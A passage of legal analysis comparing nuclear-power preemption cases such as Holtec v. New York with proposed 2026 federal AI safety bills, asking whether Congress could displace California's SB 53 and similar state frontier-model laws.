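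Hogan-Freemole offers the Navajo Nation's Diné Natural Resource Protection Act as a law that might survive even inside the federal field. It bans uranium processing as well as mining on Navajo land, so its purpose would matter. The Act bases the ban on tribal sovereignty, traditional and spiritual values, ecology and economics. The history behind it includes more than 500 abandoned mines and a 1979 spill of 94 million gallons of radioactive liquid from a tailings pond. She believes the Act satisfies all three opinions and could be a model for states. However, a tribe's legal position differs from a state's. A challenger would also probably argue that fear of radiation is part of the Act's history. The Act's written purposes would be good evidence under an objective test, but a court that searched the record as closely as the Second Circuit did might look beyond them.

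## The nuclear test as courts apply it now: Holtec v. New York

*Virginia Uranium* produced three opinions, none of which explained how the purpose test fits with the effect test from *English*. A federal district court in Minnesota combined the two tests in *Williams v. BHI Energy* (2023). Judge Karas adopted that combined test on September 24, 2025, when he struck down a New York law against discharging radioactive water into the Hudson River.

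The *Williams* test has two steps. A court first asks whether the state law regulates a core activity. If it does, and the state enacted it for the sake of nuclear safety, the law is void. The court then applies the effect test, which voids any law that directly and substantially affects operators' radiation safety decisions, whatever its purpose and even if it regulates no core activity. Karas agreed with the Minnesota court that the effect test still bound them, because the 2019 opinions had cited *English* with approval and not overruled it.

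The mining ban in *Virginia Uranium* could probably pass the second step too. That step tests a law's effect on decisions about radiation safety. Virginia's ban had a large effect on anyone who hoped to run a mill, but it made a mill less likely without regulating how its operator would run it.

### A health bill and an economic bill

Indian Point, a nuclear plant in Buchanan, New York, has three reactors, the last of which closed in 2021. Holtec took over the plant to dismantle it and had to dispose of water containing radioactive material left from the plant's operation. This material included tritium, which treatment cannot practically remove. The plant had released millions of gallons of such water into the Hudson, and Holtec planned to release more. The estimated radiation exposure from the plant's liquid discharges was about one-thousandth of the federal limit of 25 millirem.

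In February 2023, State Senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill to ban radioactive discharges into any of the state's waters. In his supporting memorandum, Harckham noted that the Hudson supplied drinking water to more than 100,000 people and described the discharges as "not only a possible health risk, but also a serious economic risk". In May, Harckham and Assembly Member Dana Levenberg introduced identical bills with memoranda that discussed only economic harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the resulting law in August.

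The New York law prohibits discharging "any radiological substance" into the Hudson while decommissioning a nuclear plant, but only "to the extent not subject to preemption by federal law". Its findings mention property values, economic development and riverside communities' loss of the economic benefits the plant brought when running, but not health.

Holtec sued in April 2024. New York replied that the company had already broken the law by discharging water, and both sides asked Karas to decide the case without a trial.

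### Which core activity the ban touched

Holtec relied on three of the four kinds of core activity listed in Section 274(c). One of the three is the construction and operation of nuclear facilities. New York argued that this did not cover a closed plant, and Holtec never responded, so Karas treated Holtec's reliance on it as abandoned. But he noted that he had found no support for the state's view that the AEA and NRC rules apply only to operating plants.

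Holtec also relied on the provision about disposing of nuclear waste in "the ocean or sea". Karas held that the Hudson, a tidal estuary, is neither. He did not consider whether the provision covers a river that flows into the sea, since neither side had raised that question.

The remaining provision covers the disposal of other nuclear materials that the NRC has decided are hazardous enough to require a license. New York argued that water at a thousandth of the federal limit was not a hazard. Karas answered that the provision applies to materials whose disposal needs an NRC license, even if the disposal would not exceed the limits. Holtec's disposal was subject to the NRC's licensing rules, so the ban affected a core activity, which made its purpose relevant.

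### A close call on purpose

New York wanted the court to consider only the purpose stated in the law. Karas refused, because the Second Circuit had held in *Shumlin* that courts do not have to accept a state's own account of its purpose. But he first had to decide whether *Shumlin* was still good law after *Virginia Uranium*, in which Justice Gorsuch criticized searches for hidden motives.

When no Supreme Court opinion has a majority, lower courts look for the narrowest ground on which the justices who supported the judgment agreed. Karas read that ground as allowing a court to examine legislative history when a state law encroaches on a core activity. Gorsuch's broader criticism lacked a majority, and *Shumlin* concerned core activities, so on this reading the two decisions are compatible. Karas still agreed with Gorsuch's warning that "piling inference upon inference" about legislators'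 wishes could displace the compromise they had enacted.

Holtec's most obvious evidence was Harckham's February bill, which it said had become the final law. Karas would not infer anything from it. He cited Supreme Court warnings about using later legislative history to interpret an earlier law, but these apply poorly because Harckham introduced the bill before the law passed. *Pacific Gas* gave him better support, since Justice White had refused to let the failed Proposition 15 count against California's moratorium. But Proposition 15 was a separate ballot initiative, whereas in New York the same senator sponsored both measures within about three months, which makes it harder to believe that concern about health had disappeared.

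Because there was no committee report, Karas relied mainly on what the two sponsors said in debate. Harckham acknowledged that the federal government controls regulation of "health impacts" and said the bill was based on section 274(k) and *Pacific Gas*. Both sponsors repeatedly said it aimed to prevent economic harm. Karas thought they were trying to "thread a needle" that they believed *Pacific Gas* had created. Vermont's legislators, by contrast, had used economic reasons to hide their concern about safety.

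Holtec replied that the economic harm itself came from fear of radiation, as the sponsors had largely conceded. Harckham told the Senate that news of the planned release "causes panic", and Levenberg spoke of its "psychological impact" on tourism and property values. Karas held that these admissions did not "poison their motivations". He called the question "a close call" but could not conclude that the legislature's primary purpose was impermissible.

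This result is defensible, because people may avoid a river even when its water is safe, and local businesses lose money whether or not the fear is justified. But it is also generous to New York. Almost any radiation hazard could lower property values, so a state could describe most of its safety concerns as concerns about property values. In *Shumlin*, Judge Droney tested Vermont's reasons against the electricity market. Karas did not similarly test whether the ban would protect property values along a river that had already received such discharges for decades.

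### The effect test decides the case

New York prevailed on the question of the law's purpose but lost at the second step, where Karas found that the ban directly and substantially affected decisions about radiation safety because it took away a federally accepted method of disposal. Holtec would have to investigate other methods, choose one, ensure it complied with NRC rules and carry it out. The options included letting the water evaporate, storing it in vented tanks, or mixing it with clay and shipping it away by truck or train.

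New York argued that Holtec had not shown any substantial effect on safety. Karas replied that the test in *English* concerns an effect on operators' decisions about safety levels, so Holtec did not have to prove that the alternatives were more dangerous. The state also argued that every alternative was safe and cited a table of radiation doses from Indian Point in 2023. Karas pointed out that measurements of the plant's existing releases could not show whether trucking the water away would be safe.

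The low exposure therefore did not help New York at either step. The state had cited it as evidence that the choice of disposal method was unrelated to radiation safety, an argument Karas called "baffling".

He also cited earlier cases in which courts had found laws with no nuclear purpose preempted under the effect test. In *Boldt v. Northern States Power Company* (2016), a worker sued a nuclear operator under a state law against disability discrimination, alleging that the company had treated him as an alcoholic. The NRC requires operators to make sure that people with unescorted access to protected areas are reliable and do not abuse drugs or alcohol. A district court held the claim preempted because it would have forced the company to choose between liability and giving unrestricted access to someone it believed had a substance abuse problem.

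Karas ruled against New York on the effect test alone. He did not find that the law had a safety purpose, and he did not reach Holtec's conflict preemption argument. He rejected New York's counterclaim because Holtec could not be liable under a void law.

The clause limiting the ban to what federal law permits did not change the result. Such a clause might help if only some of a law's applications were preempted. But Karas treated Holtec's case as a challenge to the whole law, and once he held the ban on discharges void, the clause had nothing left to preserve.

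### What an economic purpose can still protect

After *Holtec*, a state that regulates a core activity needs a credible economic purpose to pass the first step, but that purpose is irrelevant at the second step. New York lost even though it had careful findings, sponsors who kept to them, and a judge who gave them the benefit of the doubt.

An economic purpose is most likely to save a state law from preemption when the law regulates something other than how an operator handles radiation, such as whether utilities may build new plants. New York barred an operator from using a particular method of disposing of radioactive water. In *Pacific Gas*, Justice White had already ruled out state control over how plants operate, whatever the state's reasons, so New York's defeat departs less from that decision than it may seem to.

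A state law that charges for an activity instead of banning it may still be preempted. Vermont required the operator of Vermont Yankee to pay into a clean energy fund as a condition of building dry storage for spent fuel. As Karas describes the Federal Circuit's 2012 decision, the court reasoned that the payments could deter a utility from building storage that federal law encourages, and so could affect decisions about radiation safety. New York would probably have a stronger case if it used its own money to help riverside towns, because Holtec could then choose a disposal method without regard to state law.

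If courts applied the effect test under a federal AI statute, findings about jobs or consumer prices would not save a state law from preemption if it directly changed how developers manage catastrophic risk. This is an inference, because the test comes from cases about the AEA and no court has applied it to AI.

Karas's decision also has limits as a precedent, since it does not bind other courts and his finding on purpose was unnecessary to the result. The Second Circuit is reviewing the case. *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review* (Averbach, 2026) describes the question as whether the AEA preempts New York's ban even for discharges that comply with an NRC license. The judges had yet to hear oral argument in late June 2026, according to Engineering News-Record's *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*. The court appears not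 to have ruled by early December.

### The Pilgrim decision in Massachusetts

Holtec is in a similar dispute over Pilgrim, a closed nuclear plant on Cape Cod Bay. It asked the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP) for permission to discharge up to 1.1 million gallons of treated wastewater into the bay. The agency refused in July 2024, and on September 15, 2026, its commissioner, Bonnie Heiple, dismissed Holtec's appeal.

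Heiple's ruling is a state agency's final decision, and no court has yet ruled on the dispute. The agency's announcement, reprinted in Haeffner's *MassDEP Blocks Holtec's Plan to Discharge Industrial Wastewater into Cape Cod Bay* (2026), relies on the state's Ocean Sanctuaries Act, which prohibits discharging industrial waste into protected waters. The announcement does not mention preemption. But in November 2025 the agency's chief presiding officer, Salvatore Giorlandino, had rejected Holtec's preemption argument in the recommended decision that Heiple reviewed, MassDEP's *In the Matter of Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC* (2025).

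The question of purpose was easier for Giorlandino than for Karas. The Ocean Sanctuaries Act dates from the 1970s, applies to industrial waste in general and protects the ecology and appearance of the ocean. Pilgrim's water also contains nonradioactive pollutants such as lead, copper and oil, which MassDEP had cited when it refused permission. No commercially available technology can separate these pollutants from the radioactive ones.

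On the effect test, Giorlandino thought Karas was wrong to ignore costs. He read *English* as using an operator's costs to measure how much a state law affects the operator's safety decisions. Holtec had said that evaporating the water or shipping it away would cost more, but had given no estimate, so it had not proved that the effect was substantial. MassDEP's decision also distinguishes the New York case because Holtec had already studied the alternatives for Pilgrim.

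His criticism is partly right. Karas cited *Skull Valley* to show that costs need not be calculated precisely, but the Tenth Circuit said this about a Utah law that it had found to have a safety purpose, and Karas found no such purpose in New York's law. Karas also did little to explain how much an operator's plans must change before the effect counts as substantial. But *English* refers to decisions about "radiological safety levels", and a state can directly change those decisions without costing the operator much. Minimum wage laws, the Supreme Court's example of a permissible burden, affect safety only through an operator's budget, whereas a ban on discharging radioactive water removes one of the operator's options.

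Giorlandino also rejected conflict preemption. In *Brown v. Kerr-McGee Chemical Corp.* (1985), the Seventh Circuit had held that a state-law order to remove mixed radioactive and nonradioactive waste would interfere with the NRC's choice of disposal method. At Pilgrim, the NRC had already accepted discharge, evaporation and shipment without preferring any, and Massachusetts had ruled out only one. Giorlandino acknowledged that the result might be different if the state banned all three. This reasoning is a reasonable answer on conflict preemption, but it does not help Massachusetts under the effect test, because the NRC had left the choice among the three methods to Holtec.

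Holtec may appeal to the state's Superior Court, but by late September 2026 it was considering a federal lawsuit instead, as Barnes reported in *Pilgrim nuclear plant owner contemplates federal lawsuit over radioactive water discharge* (2026). Federal judges in Massachusetts do not have to follow Karas. If one followed it, the environmental purpose of the Ocean Sanctuaries Act would probably not save the ban on Holtec's discharge, and the company might not need the cost estimates it failed to give the agency.

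## Whether a federal AI statute would occupy the field

Judge Karas could decide whether New York's discharge ban fell within the federal field because Congress had already occupied the field of nuclear safety. Congress has not done so for AI safety, so the field preemption argument against SB 53 depends on what a future statute contains. Congress could create a powerful AI regulator and still leave the states free to act, and three proposals before it in early December 2026 would do both.

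### What made the nuclear field exclusive

In the nuclear cases, courts could point to much more than the amount of federal regulation, including the earlier federal monopoly on reactors, which has no counterpart in AI. Because of that monopoly, Congress had no state reactor safety rules to displace when it let private companies into the industry. Even after that, the government kept ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium until 1964.

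The AEA also required a federal license to possess nuclear materials, as well as permission to build and run a reactor. Among the AI proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to this licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as "a full-on licensing regime" in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. An AI agency would find it much harder than the AEC did to control possession, because anyone can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, once a developer has published them.

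Secrecy was another reason to keep the states out. Under the AEA, information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear materials is "restricted data", which is secret from its creation unless the government declassifies it, and state officials could hardly supervise work they were not allowed to read about. AI companies keep the weights of most of their best models secret, but no comparable law requires this, and some bills would push companies toward disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and would let state attorneys general opt in to receive safety reports. A court would struggle to infer from such a bill that Congress considered the subject too sensitive for state officials.

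Finally, courts in the nuclear cases could rely on the 1959 amendments to the Atomic Energy Act, which divided authority between the AEC and the states. Congress has enacted no similar division of authority for AI.

A federal AI licensing agency would still resemble the AEC if it had to balance progress against safety. The AEC's need to do so was Judge Matthes's practical reason for keeping Minnesota out. The FRONTIER Act would have auditors judge whether a developer's precautions are "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could argue, as Matthes did, that a state should not be able to redo that balancing. But federal agencies weigh benefits against risks in many industries that states also regulate.

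### Federal approval does not by itself exclude the states

Prescription drugs are one such industry. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides that its benefits outweigh its risks and approves its label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how that approval affects state law. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, by a method that can let the drug reach an artery. She developed gangrene and lost her forearm. Levine sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, for failing to warn strongly enough against that method, and a Vermont jury awarded her about $7 million.

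Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved its warning and that a jury could not demand a different one. The Court rejected this argument 6–3. Federal rules let Wyeth strengthen the label without waiting for permission, so it could have obeyed both federal and state law. Justice Stevens also noted that Congress had expressly preempted some state requirements for medical devices in 1976 but had never done so for prescription drugs, although it knew about state lawsuits over drugs. He quoted *Silkwood* on Congress's decision to "stand by both concepts".

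The device clause shows how much the wording matters. It forbids states from imposing a requirement "which is different from" a federal one (quoted in Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a balloon catheter that had burst in his artery. The FDA had approved the catheter before it went on sale, and the Court held that the device clause barred his claims. The FDA had approved both the catheter and the drug after a similar review, but only the drug's manufacturer had to face a jury, because Congress had written a preemption clause for devices and none for drugs.

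*Wyeth* concerned damages after an injury, and the law is less certain on whether a state may ban a product that a federal agency has approved. In 2014 a federal judge blocked Massachusetts from banning the opioid Zohydro because the ban obstructed the FDA's work of making safe drugs available. But in 2025 the Fourth Circuit let West Virginia's near-total abortion ban stand, rejecting a drug company's argument that federal safety restrictions on the abortion pill mifepristone had occupied the field.

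Extensive federal regulation does not by itself occupy a field either. In *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), a Florida county required people who sold their blood plasma to take a hepatitis test, register with a single center and pass a breath test for alcohol before each donation. The FDA had detailed rules on plasma, and a center's owner argued that these left no room for the county's. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Marshall reasoned that agencies usually regulate in detail, so if detail were enough, nearly every agency that regulated a subject would preempt state law on it. An agency that wants its rules to be exclusive can say so, and the FDA had said in 1973 that it did not intend its rules to be exclusive.

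Marshall also rejected the argument that the federal interest was important enough to displace local law. Congress legislates only on matters of national concern, he wrote, so that concern cannot be enough for every federal statute to displace all related state law. He contrasted the county's health rules with foreign affairs, where the Constitution itself makes federal power supreme. Advanced AI falls between the two. States have long protected their residents from dangerous products, but a model that can find flaws in military software also raises national security questions.

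In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court required a challenger to find preemption in the Constitution or a statute, so the importance of the subject is not enough. Kansas had convicted three immigrants of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax withholding forms. They argued that federal law let only the federal government police fraud by people seeking unauthorized work. The Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. Justice Alito had joined the dissent in *Virginia Uranium*, but his majority opinion quoted Justice Gorsuch's warning in that case's lead opinion against relying on "some brooding federal interest". Alito also wrote that any federal field would cover only the verification of whether someone may work, which left out the tax forms. The four dissenters would have found a preempted field, but only one limited to fraud in proving that a person may work.

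These cases make it hard to infer an occupied field, but the Court has inferred one for safety rules outside nuclear power. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Washington State set rules for oil tankers on crew training, English skills and keeping watch, and required operators to report accidents. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Court unanimously held these rules preempted. Justice Kennedy refused to apply the presumption in the states' favor because the federal government had regulated shipping since the First Congress and had signed treaties on tanker safety. He concluded that Congress wanted Coast Guard rules to be the "sole source" of a tanker's duty to report such accidents.

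*Locke* is in some ways a better precedent for opponents of SB 53 than the nuclear cases. It concerned rare, very damaging accidents in an interstate industry, and one of the rules the Court held preempted required incidents to be reported to a state. But the federal government had been regulating ships for two centuries, and it has no comparable history of regulating AI.

### The 2026 proposals and their words on state law

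Members of Congress changed their approach to state law several times during 2026. The year before, the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", without creating federal rules to replace them. The House passed a version of the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as Bullock recounts.

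The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, offered federal rules in exchange. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would be the regulator. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that it would also license independent auditors. CAISI could penalize a developer for not hiring an auditor, but he doubts that it could make the developer follow the auditor's advice. This authority would be much weaker than a power to block a model.

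In return, states would lose any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could preempt the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Bullock expected courts to also strike down laws that ostensibly regulate deployment but that a company can obey only by changing how it develops a model. However, lawyers disagree about what "development" covers.

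Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the clause. They introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license auditors. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of risk. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

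The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. Unlike the June clause, this one does not expire. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, protect minors, set rules for their own use of AI, and regulate companies that deploy or use AI systems, as long as they imposed no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release.

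A lawyer for California might argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new", because the state imposed them before Congress acted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office makes that argument difficult, since it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws at which the clause "is aimed". A court might therefore take "new" to mean additional to the federal duties. The clause would also bar states from *enforcing* such laws, not only from adopting them, which makes most sense if it covers existing laws. But a summary from a sponsor's office is weaker evidence than a committee report, and Congress could settle the matter by deleting "new".

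The July bill would also leave a gap, because its preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. In a statement included in *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute otherwise praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

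Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had already disagreed over how far to go, but Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the bill the most likely route to legislation that year. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wanted any such law to include preemption. Writing for Cato, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a patchwork of state rules would be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

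By December the newest proposals had moved the other way. On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and provide emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said it left room for states "to set safeguards of their own". Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. By then Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act.

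Hashim and colleagues compared these three proposals on December 4. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would do this by requiring approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Congress had not enacted any of the three proposals as of December 5.

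If Congress passed any of the three in that form, the argument from nuclear law would fail at its first premise, at least for state laws stronger than the federal one. It is unclear whether SB 53 would count as stronger. Its deadline for incident reports, for example, is no shorter than the June draft's. A clause that protected only "stronger" state laws might leave room for dispute about laws that duplicate the federal rule.

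### Why Congress's own words usually settle the matter

Courts turn to field preemption mainly when a statute does not clearly address state law. If Congress has written an express preemption clause, a court must decide what the clause covers and has less reason to guess what else Congress wanted. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a case about cigarette warnings, the Supreme Court reasoned that defining a statute's preemptive reach "implies that matters beyond that reach are not pre-empted". The Court later described this as an inference that other evidence can overcome.

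The July version of the FRONTIER Act illustrates the difference. It would preempt much of SB 53 because it lists the subjects that SB 53 regulates. A court would compare the two texts and would not need to decide whether California had acted for safety. The purpose test from the nuclear cases would matter little, since the bill defines its forbidden areas by what a state makes developers disclose, audit or report. Trahan's office describes preemption as matching the "governance functions the Act occupies", but the bill itself does not use the language of occupation. A developer who relied on that word to argue that the bill preempts more than it lists would be asking a court to follow the office's summary over the bill's text.

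The July bill also contains a clause that resembles the Price-Anderson Act. It would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for a federal claim of willful misconduct whose rules would come from state law. The clause would not protect developers. A court could infer that Congress expected ordinary state lawsuits against AI developers to continue, much as Justice White inferred from Price-Anderson that Congress expected radiation victims to sue.

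A savings clause normally rules out field preemption of the laws it covers, but other forms of preemption can still apply. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier sued Honda for not installing an airbag in the 1987 car she had crashed. Under the federal statute, meeting a federal safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court still held, by five votes to four, that federal law preempted her claim. Federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraint systems and a gradual timetable, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have taken that choice away.

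### Four versions of a federal AI law

Suppose a state has two laws. Its publication law, modeled on SB 53, requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report safety incidents. Its shutdown law requires them to remain able to turn off every copy of a model they control, as a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have done. No court has decided such a case, so the results below are inferred from the decisions and bills already described.

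If Congress required a federal license to release a model and did not mention the states, a developer could challenge both state laws on field preemption grounds. The developer would cite *Locke* and the nuclear cases, stress national security, and argue that a single expert agency should decide what is safe enough. The state would cite *Wyeth* and *Hillsborough* to show that neither federal approval nor detailed federal rules exclude the states, and *Garcia* to argue that preemption must have a basis in the statute. The state has the better case, mainly because the statute would have no text like the 1959 amendments and AI lacks the history of federal regulation that supported preemption in *Locke*.

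The publication law would be safer than the shutdown law, because a developer can publish a plan without changing anything the federal agency approved. It could still be preempted, as a state reporting duty was in *Locke*. The shutdown law would require a particular safeguard, much like a state rule that a reactor must have a certain backup generator. It would be more vulnerable if the federal agency had considered the same safeguard and deliberately left the choice to developers, as regulators had done with airbags in *Geier*. A court could then strike it down for conflicting with federal law without finding that Congress had occupied the field.

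Drawing on the nuclear cases, Bullock also points out that courts rarely, if ever, define a field so broadly that it covers every state law on an important new technology. Even a court that found that a federal statute occupied the field of frontier model safety would probably leave state rules on self-driving cars or the use of AI in hiring in place.

A savings clause would change the result for both laws. If the licensing statute preserved state laws that give greater protection, the developer could not plausibly claim that Congress had occupied the field. It could argue only that a specific state requirement conflicted with federal law. For example, a federal order might require a developer to keep a dangerous software flaw secret until companies had repaired it, while the state's publication law required the developer to disclose it at once. The federal order would prevail, but the state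 could enforce the rest of its law.

The two state laws would fare differently if Congress imposed disclosure duties and added an express preemption clause like the one in the July FRONTIER Act. The clause would preempt the publication law, which covers two of the clause's three listed subjects. It would not reach the shutdown law, which requires no disclosure, audit or report. But the bill's savings provisions do not clearly protect the shutdown law either, because they preserve state control over deployment only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release.

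Implied preemption would matter again for a law in that gap. The developer could argue that the Secretary's power to suspend dangerous models shows that Congress wanted only federal officials to decide when a model must stop running. The state would have a good answer in the bill's wording, which makes the Secretary's procedure the exclusive means by which "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States" may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Legislators who specified these federal actors so carefully could easily have added the states. Together with the inference from *Cipollone*, this makes field preemption of the shutdown law unlikely, though the state would have to litigate to be sure.

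Voluntary federal testing would give a developer the weakest argument for preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft included such a program. If the program stood alone, a state law could not contradict any federal duty, because developers could decline to take part. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), the Supreme Court even allowed Arizona to make a voluntary federal program compulsory. The state required its employers to use E-Verify, an online system for checking whether a new employee may work, although federal law let most employers choose whether to use it and barred the Secretary of Homeland Security from requiring them to do so.

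Congress could still pair voluntary testing with a broad express clause and displace both state laws. It did something similar in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which reduced federal control of airline fares and routes and barred states from regulating them. Bullock notes that the Act left most state aviation law in place, including airport zoning and luggage liability rules. Any preemption would come from the clause, not the testing program.

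### Executive orders and voluntary reviews

The Trump administration has begun to supervise frontier models without waiting for Congress. Bullock describes an executive order that called for a voluntary program led by the National Security Agency to test models' hacking abilities before release. In December 2026, a White House task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

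An executive order cannot occupy a field, because only Congress can reserve a subject to the federal government, and it must do so by statute. President George W. Bush directed state courts to follow an international court's ruling on the rights of Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas, since neither Congress nor a treaty had given him that power. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws was subject to the same limit. It told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, where the government would still need to rely on some other federal law.

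An executive action that rests on a statute can override a state law that conflicts with it. On June 12, 2026, the administration used its powers over exports to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. While that order was in force, no state could have required Anthropic to provide that access. But the order covered only who could use one model, so California could still enforce SB 53's duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents.

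## Whether catastrophic-risk safety can be separated from other aims

Even if Congress clearly reserved AI safety to the federal government, courts would still have to decide which state laws are about AI safety. That is easy for SB 53, which refers to catastrophic risk throughout, but harder for a law that makes chatbots safer for children, because a company may have to change the same model that worries national security officials in order to comply.

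### The edge of the nuclear field

The nuclear field has a fairly clear boundary because it concerns a physical hazard. Instruments can measure radiation, and federal rules set numerical limits on it, such as the 25 millirem limit that applied to Indian Point's discharges. The AEA also specifies the materials it covers, chiefly uranium, thorium, plutonium and radioactive by-products. Companies mostly handle these at licensed sites. In *Virginia Uranium*, even the dissenters accepted that federal control over uranium on private land begins only after mining.

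A state law about nuclear waste can serve several aims. The spent fuel filling California's storage pools was a radiation hazard, and it also threatened to raise electricity rates. In a case about the Hanford site, the Ninth Circuit declined to separate Washington's rules on radioactive waste from its rules on the other waste mixed with it. Courts have had to use the purpose and effect tests to decide which of these laws are preempted. They would probably face this problem more often with AI, because no instrument measures how dangerous a model is the way a dosimeter measures radiation.

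### Drawing the field by type of harm

Congress could reserve for itself only the prevention of very large harms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

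The July FRONTIER Act tightened this definition. The harm must arise from a single incident to which the model materially contributes, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

The best argument for this approach is that it follows the reason for federal involvement. States could still regulate biased hiring software or voice cloning, and courts could take the definition of catastrophic risk from existing statutes. The European Union's rules would be a much vaguer model. They also cover violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

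The same AI capability can cause harm above or below the threshold for catastrophic risk. Suppose a model helps criminals shut down hospital computers. Three patients might die, or sixty, depending on how many hospitals use the same software. A state law requiring developers to prevent such attacks would reduce both risks, and nobody could say in advance which one it mainly addressed. The AI definition depends on a forecast of something that may never happen, whereas a radiation limit applies to a measurable dose.

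### Drawing the field by training compute

Congress could instead reserve the regulation of certain models for the federal government. The usual measure for selecting them is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Both House texts set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

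The threshold is the closest AI equivalent to the AEA's list of materials. A developer can estimate before training begins whether a model will exceed it, and a state cannot change that by describing its law differently. The threshold would also limit the field to a few models. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above it in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen within a factor of ten below it. Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House in April, was missing from the count, probably because outsiders knew too little about its training. A court might therefore need the developer's own records to determine whether the field covered a model.

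A more serious problem is that compute is an imperfect guide to danger. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California safety bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it covered. The European Union's AI Office can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Under the July bill, however, the new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If Congress reserved only the models above the threshold to the federal government, the reasoning in *Virginia Uranium* suggests that states could regulate a dangerous model below it for safety, but not the larger ones.

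A compute threshold can also make the field too broad. People use the same frontier model to write software, screen job applicants and help children with homework. If Congress reserved every question about that model, the field would include much of consumer and employment law as it applies to AI.

### Drawing the field by activity

The June draft instead bars states from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. It defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training the model, and evaluating whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate activities "upon or after" deployment. The law firm Proskauer reported that the White House had also asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI development.

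An activity test has the best support in the nuclear cases, since *Virginia Uranium* gave more weight to the activity a state regulates than to the state's motive. Developers could also apply the test, because they know when they are training a model and when they are selling access to it.

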